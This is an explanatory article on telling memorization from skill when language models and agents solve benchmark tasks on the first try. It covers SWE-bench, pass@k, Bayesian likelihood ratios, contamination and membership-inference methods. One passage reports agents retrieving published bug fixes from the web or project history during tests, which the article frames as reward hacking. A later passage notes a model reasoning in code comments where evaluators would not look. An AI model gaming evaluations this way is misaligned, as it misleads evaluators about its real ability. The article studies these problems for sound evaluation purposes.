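# Does a model solving a task on its first attempt indicate memorization or genuine skill?

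## First attempts, memorization and skill

Developers of large language models measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a set way of marking the answers. Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are language models that act in steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. The tasks often come from public sources with their solutions attached, and models learn from enormous amounts of public text. An agent that solves a benchmark task on its first attempt may therefore be showing skill, which is the ability to solve tasks of that kind without having seen them before, or memorization, which is recalling something about that particular task from training.

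*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working on a bug in Django, a popular Python framework for building websites. Django generates a small function to display the value of certain data fields, and it had overwritten a function that a user wrote under the same name. The agent listed the project's files, searched one folder for the function's name, and opened the right file at the matching lines. There it saw that Django installed its own function without checking whether the user had already supplied one. The repair is to add that check. The agent found the faulty code within the first few of its 37 actions.

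The agent in the Django run may have been so fast because it remembered the fix, or at least the file. Or it may have worked quickly without remembering either, because the bug report contains the function's name, a search for that name turns up the file, and the flaw is visible a few lines away. An agent can also look up the answer during the test, since Django's developers fixed this bug years ago and published the fix. Nothing in the Django run suggests this happened, but other agents do it often. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's analysis for the coding-tool company Cursor, used a second model to read 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real bugs. Each trajectory is the full record of an agent's actions, observations and written reasoning on one task. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known fix, mostly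 from the web and sometimes from the project's stored history.

When Jain closed off both routes, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, a smaller drop than the 63% would suggest. The agent had retrieved fixes for about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks by some other means. The scores don't show whether it worked out those solutions or remembered them.

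Evaluators can easily prevent a model from looking up the answer during a test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the usual precautions, which are to deny the agent network access and delete all project history later than the bug report. Recall from training is harder to prevent because it happens inside the model.

### How a SWE-bench task works

The Django bug comes from SWE-bench, the source of much of the evidence on this question. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) to 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

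In each task, the agent receives the text of the issue and the repository (the project's complete code) as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests or the fix that human developers wrote, which the SWE-bench literature calls the gold patch. After the agent edits the code and submits it, the evaluators run two sets of tests. The first set failed because of the bug, and the second already passed and should still pass. The submission has to pass every test in both sets.

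The issue text averages 195 words. The codebase averages 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, and the reference solution changes 33 of those lines. Finding the lines to change is therefore a good part of the task, and probably the part where having seen the project before helps most.

Most recent work uses SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI published in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on it, as announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found the set rather narrow. Django alone supplies nearly half the tasks, and half the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Reviewers judged that 39% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer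 less than 15 minutes, and the reference solutions to these tasks change five lines on average. A fix that short is easy both to memorize and to work out, so it is hard to tell which a model did.

The usual score is pass@1. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took the measure pass@k from earlier work and supplied a better way to estimate it. They sampled n solutions to each problem, counted the number c that passed the tests, and computed

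pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all problems,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the chance that at least one of k randomly drawn solutions passes. For k = 1 it shrinks to c/n, the plain success rate of a single try. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems by that measure, and 70.2% when it had 100 tries at each. The average hides a wide spread. On three problems that the paper prints as examples, a single sample passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A success on the first try could come from any of the three.

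Agents are too expensive to run 200 times per task, so their pass@1 is estimated from far fewer runs. *Structurally Aligned Subtask-Level Memory for Software Engineering Agents* (2026) averages three runs. Passing also doesn't mean that a patch is good enough to merge. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), open-source maintainers reviewed agents' patches and would not have merged many that passed.

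### Three meanings of "first attempt"

Pass@1 counts each submission as one attempt, so an agent can write a wrong fix, run it, see it fail and start over before submitting, without affecting its score. On SWE-bench Verified, Chen, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini averaged 11 actions and about 1,600 output tokens (words or pieces of words) per task, while DeepSeek-v4-Flash averaged 46 actions and 14,500 tokens. Epoch AI permits up to two million tokens per task, not counting text that the model rereads.

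Some systems write several complete solutions and submit the one that looks best. The official SWE-bench leaderboard lists these systems together with simple ones that make a single pass. Brand and Denain recommend watching the score for a single trajectory because it is closer to what users of coding tools get.

A stricter meaning of "first attempt" concerns the agent's first action. Exploration is the work an agent does to find things out before it commits to a solution, such as listing files, searching, reading and running small probes. An agent whose first step is to open the file that needs repair has done no exploration. The agent in the Django case listed files and searched first, but it searched only the folder that mattered. A person new to Django would have had less reason to start there.

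The third meaning of "first attempt" is the first answer a model reaches in its reasoning. Many current models write out long reasoning before they give a final answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, tested whether the first answer in that reasoning is already right, using eight reasoning models and five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to mark every candidate answer in the reasoning, then compared each candidate with the next. More than 90% of the passages after the first candidate left the answer unchanged, and together these passages raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

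The models' first candidate answer was usually also their last, but the data suggest that they didn't know it at once. Between about half and five sixths of the tokens came before the first candidate, and it came later on the harder problem sets.

Other studies differ on how early the outcome is settled. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when a model's first reasoning step pointed to a wrong answer, the final answer was likely to be wrong too. Models wrote at similar length even when the first step was already sufficient, so a long text is poor evidence of a real search. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) tested three small models on problems with more than one valid solution. It cut their reasoning at regular intervals and sampled 16 continuations from each cut to see how firmly the model had settled on a solution. Commitment to the final solution typically reached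 90% only after 40% to 80% of the reasoning, depending on the model and the size of the problem. These findings describe written reasoning, which may not match how a model computes its answer.

A correct first attempt is much stronger evidence of memorization in some of the three senses than in others. A model can make a correct first submission after hours of honest trial and error. Trial and error is a much less likely explanation when the model's first action is correct, or when it answers correctly before any reasoning.

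### Grades of memorization

At one extreme, a model has memorized the solution word for word. When OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash the ID of another Django task and asked for the task's text and fix, the model produced both, including the new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. A model may also remember less, such as which file or function the developers changed, the idea of the fix without its wording, or only a related fact. For example, GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning roughly which Django version had introduced a certain parameter.

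Chen, Yang and colleagues tried to measure how common these grades are on SWE-bench Verified. They gave each model a task's ID and a few fragments of the issue, without access to the repository, and revealed more fragments round by round. Human experts then judged whether the answers contained task-specific details that the prompt had not supplied. For every model, more than 65% of the tasks showed what the experts considered clear evidence of leakage, and for more than 18% the model recalled concrete parts of the patch or the tests. The 18% figure is more reliable because the larger one includes tasks where the model only named an affected file or function, which somebody who knows Django well could sometimes guess from the issue alone.

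The mildest form of memorization is familiarity with the codebase. Chen, Yang and colleagues also gave the agent the Django display bug in a copy of the repository with renamed folders, files and classes. This time it needed 217 actions and produced the same patch. This is a single case, and the agent may still have recognised the bug despite the new names. But most likely, knowing Django made the agent fast, and it could have fixed the bug without that knowledge.

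A developer who has maintained Django for ten years also goes straight to the right folder, and employers pay for that familiarity. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito et al., 2021) borrows a distinction from psychology between episodic memory, which holds particular events, and semantic memory, which holds general knowledge. Remembering the patch for one bug is like episodic memory, and knowing where Django keeps its field definitions is like semantic memory. Whether familiarity with Django should count against the agent depends on what the score is for. Such familiarity is real skill at working on Django, but it is much less useful for predicting how the agent will do on a company's private code, which no model has seen.

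### Would it have solved the task anyway?

Whether a model's first-attempt success indicates memorization or skill depends on whether it would have solved the task had it never seen it. Evidence that the model remembers something about the task is not enough to determine this, because it may not have needed the memory.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues gave the idea an exact form for text. For a document x, and a measure M of how accurately a model predicts it,

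mem(x) = average M over models trained with x − average M over models trained without x.

They trained 400 small models on each of three datasets, giving each model a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had seen any one document and 300 had not. Text that all the models predicted well got a low score, because seeing it made no difference. The hardest text also got a low score, because the models failed to learn it even when they had seen it. Text of intermediate difficulty scored highest. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), for instance, still uses this definition.

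Suppose a model solves a task 90% of the time, and would have solved it 60% of the time without any exposure to it. Exposure clearly helped, but two thirds of the successes would have happened anyway, and we can't tell from one successful run whether it was among them. Exposure and skill are both present, and that run can't be cleanly classified as memorized or skilled.

Another Django task shows the same mixture in a real model. The task is to stop Django from querying its database when a login attempt has no username. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 the task's ID and part of the sentence describing this change, and the model produced the two lines that the developers had added, with the condition worded identically. This is good evidence that the model had seen the fix before, but the sentence nearly specifies what to write, and a competent programmer would write something very similar. The model also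 put the lines slightly too early, before the step where Django looks for a missing username among the other arguments, so it was not reproducing the fix exactly.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues found that documents with many near-copies score low on their measure, because removing one copy leaves the others in place. Public bug fixes have copies all over the web, so "never seen it" has to mean that the training data didn't contain the task, its solution, or any close variant of either. The presence of such material is called contamination. It can help a model even if the model couldn't recite a line of it, and OpenAI compares this to students seeing the questions and answers before an exam.

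Training a frontier model hundreds of times to settle the question for 500 bugs is impractical. The practical substitute is to use unseen tasks, whose solutions did not exist before the model's training cutoff, the date after which nothing more entered its training data. Developers publish cutoff dates, but these can mean different things. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" separately from a "training data cutoff", and only the training data cutoff can show that a task is unseen. Anthropic gives June 2026 for its current models. SWE-bench dates from October 2023, so it contains no unseen tasks for these models. They could therefore have learned its fixes in training, though the dates don't prove that a given model learned a given fix.

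Jimenez and colleagues foresaw this and designed their method so that others could keep adding new issues, and *SWE-rebench* (2025) automates the collection. In an early comparison by date, they gave each model the files that needed changing. Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the tasks from before 2023 and 4.23% of the later ones, and most other models showed similarly small differences. GPT-4, which was tested on a quarter of the tasks, solved 1.96% of the earlier ones and none of the later ones. With success rates this low, solving a few more or fewer tasks would have changed the result.

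## How much an immediate success shows

An immediate success points to memorization only if the model would probably have failed without the memory. Suppose two models each fix the same bug with their first submission. One rarely fixes a bug it has never seen, so its success is suspicious. The other fixes four out of five new bugs, so it would probably have succeeded even if this bug was not in its training data.

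Statisticians express the strength of such evidence as a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is under two rival explanations. For a first-attempt success it is

likelihood ratio = P(success at once | memorized) / P(success at once | not memorized),

where P means probability and the vertical bar means "given that". "Memorized" means here that the model remembers enough of this task's solution to make use of it, and "success at once" means that its first submission passes. If the ratio is 1, the success is equally likely either way and tells the evaluator nothing.

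The ratio alone doesn't give the probability that the model memorized the task. That also depends on the prior, which is the probability an evaluator would have given before seeing the result. Bayes' theorem combines the two, and it is simplest in terms of odds (the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false):

odds after the success = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

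### A worked example

In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 tasks, a model remembers the solutions to 200, so the prior probability that it remembers the solution to any given task is 20%. It solves 180 of those 200 tasks (90%) on its first attempt and fails the other 20 because it misremembers something. The number of first-attempt successes among the remaining 800 tasks depends on how well the model does without memory.

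| Success rate without memory | Likelihood ratio | Successes with memory | Successes without memory | Probability that a success was memorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (weak model) | 9 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 80% (strong model) | 1.125 | 180 | 640 | 22% |
| 1% (tasks almost nobody could solve unaided) | 90 | 180 | 8 | 96% |

The formula gives the same results. A prior of 20% is odds of 0.25. For the weak model, multiplying these odds by 9 gives 2.25, which is a probability of 69%.

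An evaluator who attributed every immediate success to memorization would be wrong about 80 of the weak model's 260 immediate successes and 640 of the strong model's 820, even though both models have memorized the same solutions.

A strong model's success is weak evidence of memorization, even if the model always solves the tasks it remembers. If it solves 80% of unseen tasks, the ratio can't exceed 1.25, because the numerator can't exceed 1. Starting from a prior of 20%, a success can raise the probability of memorization to 24% at most. A failure is more informative for this model. It fails 10% of the tasks it remembers and 20% of the others, so a failure halves the odds of memorization and lowers the probability to 11%.

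A model may also have been able to solve a remembered task without remembering it. In the example, if the 200 remembered tasks are no harder than the rest, the strong model would have solved 160 of them anyway, so memory adds only 20 successes and raises its score from 80% to 82%. The weak model would have solved only 20, so memory adds 160 successes and raises its score from 10% to 26%.

The result depends heavily on the prior. A prior of 20% is close to the stricter of the two leakage figures that Chen, Yang and colleagues reported for SWE-bench Verified, but their looser figure would put it at 65% or more. Starting from 65%, a success raises the probability to 94% for the weak model and 68% for the strong one, so the strong model's figure comes almost entirely from the prior.

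A model's average success rate is also only a rough guide to its chance of solving a particular task. Of the three Codex problems, Codex had a 0.9 chance of solving the easiest and a 0.005 chance of solving the hardest. If a model that remembers a solution succeeds 90% of the time, the ratio is 1 for the easiest problem and 180 for the hardest. Immediate success is therefore still good evidence of memorization on tasks that a model without exposure should fail, but there are fewer of those as models improve. Running the model again can't establish whether it remembered the solution, because a model can solve an easy task ten times out of ten without remembering anything about it.

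### First attempts on unseen tasks

To use the ratio, an evaluator needs to know how often a model succeeds on its first attempt at tasks it cannot have seen. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a two-day contest for high school students, is a good source of such tasks because its six problems, each requiring a full proof, are new each year. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test on the 2026 contest, which took place on 21 and 22 March, after the model's training cutoff. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February.

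The model wrote ten proofs for each problem, with maximum reasoning effort and no tools. Anthropic averaged the marks over all ten instead of taking the best, so the result measures single attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each proof so that the judges would not see the original wording. Three models then marked it, and the lowest mark counted. The average was 97.6%. Two of the judges were Anthropic models, one of them Mythos Preview itself, but the third, Gemini, found no fault in 58 of the 60 proofs.

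If a model succeeds this often on new problems, solving an older one on its first attempt gives a likelihood ratio of at most 1.03 in favor of memorization. Such a success by Mythos Preview on an older olympiad problem would raise a 20% prior probability of memorization to less than 21%. The same success would be noticeably stronger evidence of memorization if it came from Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 42.3% on the same contest. That score is an average mark, not a count of complete proofs, but treating it as a success rate gives a ratio of about 2 and a probability of about 35%. Six problems are a small sample, though, even with ten attempts at each.

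In a broader test, *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 research calculations from specialists in areas of physics ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The answers are hard-to-guess numbers or sequences of numbers, and as far as the organisers know, none was publicly available when they ran the tests. They gave each agent one run per problem with web access and another without it.

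| Agent's model | Solved with web access | Solved without web access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

These are one-try scores in the sense that each agent submitted one answer per problem, but the agents could write scripts, look at the output and correct themselves for up to eight hours on most problems. There was only one run, so a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%. The scores without web access are better to use in the likelihood ratio because the agent couldn't look anything up.

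The organisers could not rule out leaks entirely. Some contributors had used AI tools while solving their own problems, and one solution was published after the tests. But the grading produced good evidence against simple recall. GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have several more answers wrong. When the organisers checked with the contributors, they found subtle errors in the contributors' solutions, and in each case Astra's answer matched the corrected one. A model that had memorized the contributors' answers would have repeated their mistakes.

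The models did rely on memory in another way. Many of the problems need detailed formulas from published papers, and one uses notation that a person could not understand without looking up the paper. Blocking the web made little difference to most scores, so Chandra and colleagues concluded that the models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. This is the same kind of memory as knowing where Django keeps its field definitions. It helps with new problems as well as old ones, so it should count toward the success rate a model would have without memorizing the task.

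The differences between models are clearer in *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a physics benchmark in which a model either derives a published result or works out what follows when the theoretical conditions change. Five models scored between 49% and 68% on the published results, and between 19% and 74% on the changed problems without access to references. If we again assume that a model solves 90% of the tasks it remembers, an immediate success on a changed problem would raise the probability that the model remembered it from 20% to about 55% for the weakest model and 23% for the strongest.

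None of these tests involves repairing software. For that, Claude Opus 4.8's score of 73% in Jain's test without access to the published fixes gives a rough idea of the success rate to expect. If the agent solved all of those tasks without recall, the likelihood ratio could be no higher than about 1.4. Some of the successes probably did involve recall, which would make the success rate without it lower and the ratio higher. To measure the difference, an evaluator would need to test the agent on recent bugs of similar difficulty.

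### Problems nobody had solved

Open research problems seem to be the safest choice of unseen task, because they have no known solution for a model to memorize. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model completely solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems it was given, and completely solved about 6%.

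OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and Leech and colleagues count 14 others that needed repairs. These corrections hardly change the overall rate. At release, 42% of the manuscripts came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

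The prior probability of memorization is close to zero here, so a success is much less suspicious than the ratio of about 10 would otherwise make it. That ratio comes from a success rate of 9% without memory, as in the worked example. Even if the model remembered one solution in a thousand from an overlooked old paper, a success would raise the probability of memorization only to about 1%. The success is strong evidence of skill because there was almost certainly nothing to recall. A low success rate makes a success suspicious only if there was also a solution the model could have learned.

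The manuscripts also make the 1% row of the worked example harder to apply. That row describes tasks almost nobody could solve unaided, but the relevant success rate is the model's own. The 372 problems include 90 from a list of 500 leading open problems ranked by AI systems. Someone judging the model by mathematicians' record on these 90 would have put its chance of solving each one near zero. Evaluators face the same difficulty when they call a benchmark task almost impossible and treat any success on it as proof of a leak.

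Whether the 9% is a first-attempt rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI produced most of the results with a single prompt to a single agent. But the results took about three hours of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens. The agent could have tried and dropped many approaches in that time. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't check how much guidance the other prompts contained. It is also unclear how often the model tried the problems on which it made no progress. The 9% is best read as the share of problems on which the model succeeds after one request and several hours of work.

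The count of 4,000 is still valuable because a rate can't be calculated without it. A few months earlier, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results that the company described as a selection. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each but didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. The ten solved problems could be out of twelve or out of a thousand. They show that the model can solve such problems, but the denominator of the likelihood ratio can't be calculated from them.

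OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) avoids this kind of selection because it covers all ten problems in a challenge from research mathematicians, who had solved the problems but not published their solutions. But OpenAI tried the problems repeatedly while its model was still in training, so these results don't give a first-attempt rate either.

### Answers without written reasoning

Success after hours of work is weak evidence of memorization. An immediate answer to a hard mathematics question looks more suspicious, because the model seems to have had no time to solve it. Experiments with Claude Opus 4.5 tested how much a model can do when it must answer immediately.

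The researcher showed the model ten solved examples and then a new problem, and began the model's reply with "Answer:" so that it had to answer immediately. The 907 problems came mostly from American middle school contests and Hungarian high school contests, with about 40 from a recent tournament held after the model's training cutoff. The researcher guessed that most of the older problems were in the training data, but usually without the answer next to the question. Memorization is therefore harder to rule out than with the USAMO problems, though much easier than with the usual benchmarks.

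Opus 4.5 answered 45% of the problems correctly without any written reasoning and 91% with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. If the model answers 90% of memorized problems correctly, a correct immediate answer has a likelihood ratio of about 2 in favor of memorization, which raises a 20% prior to about 33%. After written reasoning, the ratio is about 1, so a correct answer isn't evidence either way. A success without reasoning is therefore stronger evidence of memorization, but an evaluator who called every correct immediate answer memorized would still usually be wrong.

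On three well-known older benchmarks of competition problems, Opus 4.5 answered 80–90% correctly without reasoning and did about as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones. On the 907 problems, however, its success rate fell steadily as the difficulty rose. A model should do worse on harder problems if it works out the answers, but not necessarily if it remembers them. Similar success on easy and hard problems is therefore better evidence of memorization than any single success, although it only shows that a collection is contaminated, not which answers the model recalled. Opus 4.5 itself rated the difficulty of the problems, so the ratings are approximate.

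A further experiment suggests that the model was calculating. The researcher put meaningless text, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, between the problem and the answer. This raised the score from 45% to 51%, and repeating the problem five times had the same effect. A language model performs some computation for every token it reads, so even meaningless text lets it do more computation before answering. Changing how the prompt described the filler made almost no difference, which is evidence against the possibility that the model took the filler as a hint to try harder. The gain may come mainly from better arithmetic, since these problems contain a lot of it.

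Models released before 2024 could not use filler in this way without special training. Wang and colleagues (2026) found in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that the ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. An immediate answer will therefore probably become weaker evidence of memorization over time, as a correct first submission already has.

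Evaluators also have to check that the model isn't reasoning somewhere else. With its reasoning mode switched off, Opus 4.5 did almost as well as usual on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. But it could still run Python code, and it reasoned in long code comments, printed something simple and then repeated the process. Anyone who looked only at the reasoning setting would have counted these as answers without reasoning, and might have concluded that the model remembered them.

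### Close variants of new tasks

A task can be newer than a model's training cutoff and still resemble something in the training data. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the contest before the USAMO, has new problems every year, and developers long used it to compare models. MathArena, a project that tests models on recent mathematics contests, found that some problems in the 2025 AIME had close variants online before the contest. A model could have learned the solution to such a variant and used it to solve the new problem on its first attempt.

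This inflates the apparent success rate on unseen tasks, which makes memorization look less likely than it is. Suppose the model has memorized variants of a fifth of the supposedly unseen tasks and solves 90% of that fifth. The weak model in the worked example, whose true rate is 10%, would then appear to solve 26% of unseen tasks. The likelihood ratio would fall from 9 to about 3.5, and the probability of memorization after a success from 69% to 46%. The strong model's apparent rate would rise only from 80% to 82%, which makes almost no difference.

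Variants of the problems probably don't explain much of the USAMO result. Any variant that was online well before March 2026 could also have been in the training data of Claude Opus 4.6, which scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview may have memorized more of them, but to explain its score, it would have had to memorize useful variants of nearly every problem.

Contributors often wrote the physics problems in *TheoPhysEval* by changing a calculation from one of their recent papers so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. One problem is to find the Page time of a black hole, a turning point in how information escapes from it, in four-dimensional spacetime. The original paper covers five dimensions. A physicist who had worked on that paper needed about a day to adapt the calculation. With web access, the agents using Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 applied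 the paper's five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer. So a model can also fail a close variant by reusing the old solution, if the new task changes something that solution depends on.

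## Low perplexity on known solutions

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. An evaluator who can see these probabilities can feed the model a benchmark's reference solution and check how well it predicts each token. A model that learned the solution in training should predict it unusually well. The evaluator can measure this on every task, including the ones the model fails.

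The usual summary of the predictions is perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)),

where N is the number of tokens in the solution, the sum runs over all of them, and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose a fix has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9. The logarithms are −0.105, −0.223, −0.051 and −0.105, with an average of −0.121, and exp(0.121) is about 1.13. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model was certain of every token. A perplexity of 10 would mean that it was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens.

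### Predictable fixes

Low perplexity doesn't show that a model has memorized a solution, because much code is easy to predict. For example, the Django login fix makes a function stop early when the username is missing. Python programmers write such checks in almost the same words, and the surrounding code supplies the variable names. A competent model could easily assign the probabilities above without ever having seen the fix.

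Suppose that seeing the login fix in training lowers the model's perplexity on it from 1.13 to 1.05, and that partly memorizing a much stranger fix lowers its perplexity on that one from 4 to 2. An evaluator who flags everything below 1.2 would flag the login fix whether or not the model had seen it, but would not flag the strange fix, even though memorization lowered perplexity more there.

Perplexity on unseen code also falls as models get better at programming, so a fixed cutoff flags strong models for memorization more often than weak ones. Perplexity depends on the context too. A fix is usually easier to predict given the whole faulty file than given the issue text alone, because the file contains most of the names the fix uses.

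### The least likely tokens

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Researchers usually score their methods by AUC, which is the chance that a method rates a random text from the training data as more likely to be in it than a random text from outside. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Text that is new to a model often contains a few tokens that are hard to predict, such as the wording of an error message. Perplexity averages these with the easy ones. In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) used only the hard ones. Their measure, Min-K%, is the average log probability of the k% of tokens with the lowest probability, and they set k to 20. Suppose a fix has ten tokens. Eight have a probability of 0.95 whether or not the model has seen the fix, and the other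 two rise from 0.05 to 0.5 if it has. Perplexity then falls from 1.90 to 1.20, and Min-K% rises from −3.0 to −0.7.

To test the measure, they built WikiMIA from 394 Wikipedia articles on events from before 2017, which the models had probably seen, and 394 on events from 2023 or later, which they could not have seen. Min-K% reached an average AUC of 0.72 over five models, compared with 0.67 for perplexity. They also planted questions from four benchmarks in a small training corpus, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on it, and tested how well each measure separated the planted questions from others they had held back. Min-K% reached an AUC of 0.86 and perplexity 0.84. The results depended heavily on the training settings. On one of the four benchmarks, lowering the learning rate tenfold reduced Min-K%'s AUC from 0.91 to 0.64.

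Boilerplate still causes false positives, because even its least likely tokens are fairly likely. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% tends to flag unseen text that consists of common words. A more recent method, from *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), concentrates on the tokens where the model's top guess is wrong. Tokens it guesses correctly reveal little, because the model would usually give them a high probability whether or not it had trained on the text. The model would probably guess most of the login fix correctly, leaving a method like this few tokens to use, which is reasonable for a fix that anyone could have written.

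### Comparing the score with a baseline

An evaluator can account for boilerplate more directly by also computing the text's perplexity under a reference model that has not seen it, then comparing the two perplexities. In the example above, the ratio would be 1.05/1.13, or 0.93, for the login fix and 2/4, or 0.5, for the strange fix, so the comparison correctly ranks the strange fix as more likely to be memorized. This method approximates, with less compute, the comparison by Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, who trained hundreds of models with and without each document.

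A suitable reference model is hard to find because it should have learned from the same kind of data as the model under test, but not from the same documents. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* and found that most worked poorly. Developers all collect what they can from the web, so their training data overlap, and any other current model has probably also seen a public Django fix. A model trained before the fix was written would not have seen it, but would also be worse at programming, which would account for part of the difference in perplexity.

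*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* avoids the second model. It splits a training text into an opening p and a continuation s, and counts the text as memorized only if two conditions hold:

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n.

The first requires the model to be reasonably likely to produce the continuation after its own opening. The second requires the continuation to be much more likely there than after other text. To estimate P(s), Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh put the same continuation after 5,000 random openings from the training data and averaged the probabilities. A passage ending in "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" had a ratio of only 3, because the name is well known, while one ending in the product name "Corsair Gold AX850" had a ratio of 1,560.

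Between 55% and 90% of the sequences that would count as memorized under the first condition alone failed the second. Even among passages that occur only once in the training data, about 40% failed it. In a small check of 50 passages, the ratio and the with-and-without comparison had a correlation of 0.71, so the ratio is a decent but inexact substitute.

For bug fixes, the ratio solves only part of the problem. It filters out continuations that are common everywhere, but a fix can be rare in general and still follow from the code before it. The login check mentions a particular variable, so it would hardly ever follow a random piece of text, but a good programmer would expect it after the Django function. Its ratio would therefore be high even for a model that had worked out the fix. The metric has also been validated only on models straight from pretraining, while agents run on models that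 have had substantial further training.

### Results under fair controls

Old and new Wikipedia articles differ in more ways than whether a model has seen them, which casts doubt on the promising early results on WikiMIA. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, sorted the same articles without using a language model. A rule based only on the dates in the text caught 52% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones. A simple classifier based on the words in the text caught 95%. The best published method, which used a language model, had caught 43%. On each of the eight collections they examined, some method that used no language model did better than the published ones.

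Duan and colleagues removed the difference in dates by using the Pile, a public training corpus with a held-back test portion, and the Pythia models, which were trained on the rest of it. For nearly every kind of text, the AUC of all five methods they tried stayed below 0.6. On Wikipedia articles, comparison with a reference model reached 0.58 for the largest model. When they replaced the held-back articles with articles from August 2023 or later, the same method on the same model reached 0.80. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini and colleagues, 2024) reports that the AUC of Min-K% dropped from almost 0.7 on WikiMIA to about 0.5 on Wikipedia articles from the Pile.

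Even a one-month gap in publication dates can matter. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, compared physics, mathematics and computing papers from the last month before a training cutoff with papers from the month after. Das and colleagues report that, at a false positive rate of 1%, the best method with access to a model identified 2.5% of the earlier papers, while a search for telltale words without access to the model identified 2.7%.

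Duan and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results. A large model sees most documents only about once, so each leaves little trace. Held-back documents also overlap with the training data. In the held-back GitHub code, 77% of seven-word sequences also occurred in the training portion, so "unseen" code is mostly made of pieces the model has seen. GitHub was nevertheless the only domain where some methods scored above 0.6, with a maximum of 0.72.

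The same methods miss close variants of training documents. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in documents the models had seen with words of similar meaning. At a cutoff that flagged 10% of unseen text, the methods flagged at most 8% of these altered documents. So a model could have learned a bug fix from a lightly edited copy, and perplexity on the official version would probably not reveal it.

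Later studies partly revise this picture. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that these methods can succeed on pretrained language models if the tester trains dedicated reference models, which takes a great deal of compute. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 methods on OLMo 2, a family of models whose entire training data is public. They matched seen and unseen texts by quality, date and vocabulary where possible. The best methods averaged 0.68, compared with 0.66 for Min-K% and 0.65 for perplexity.

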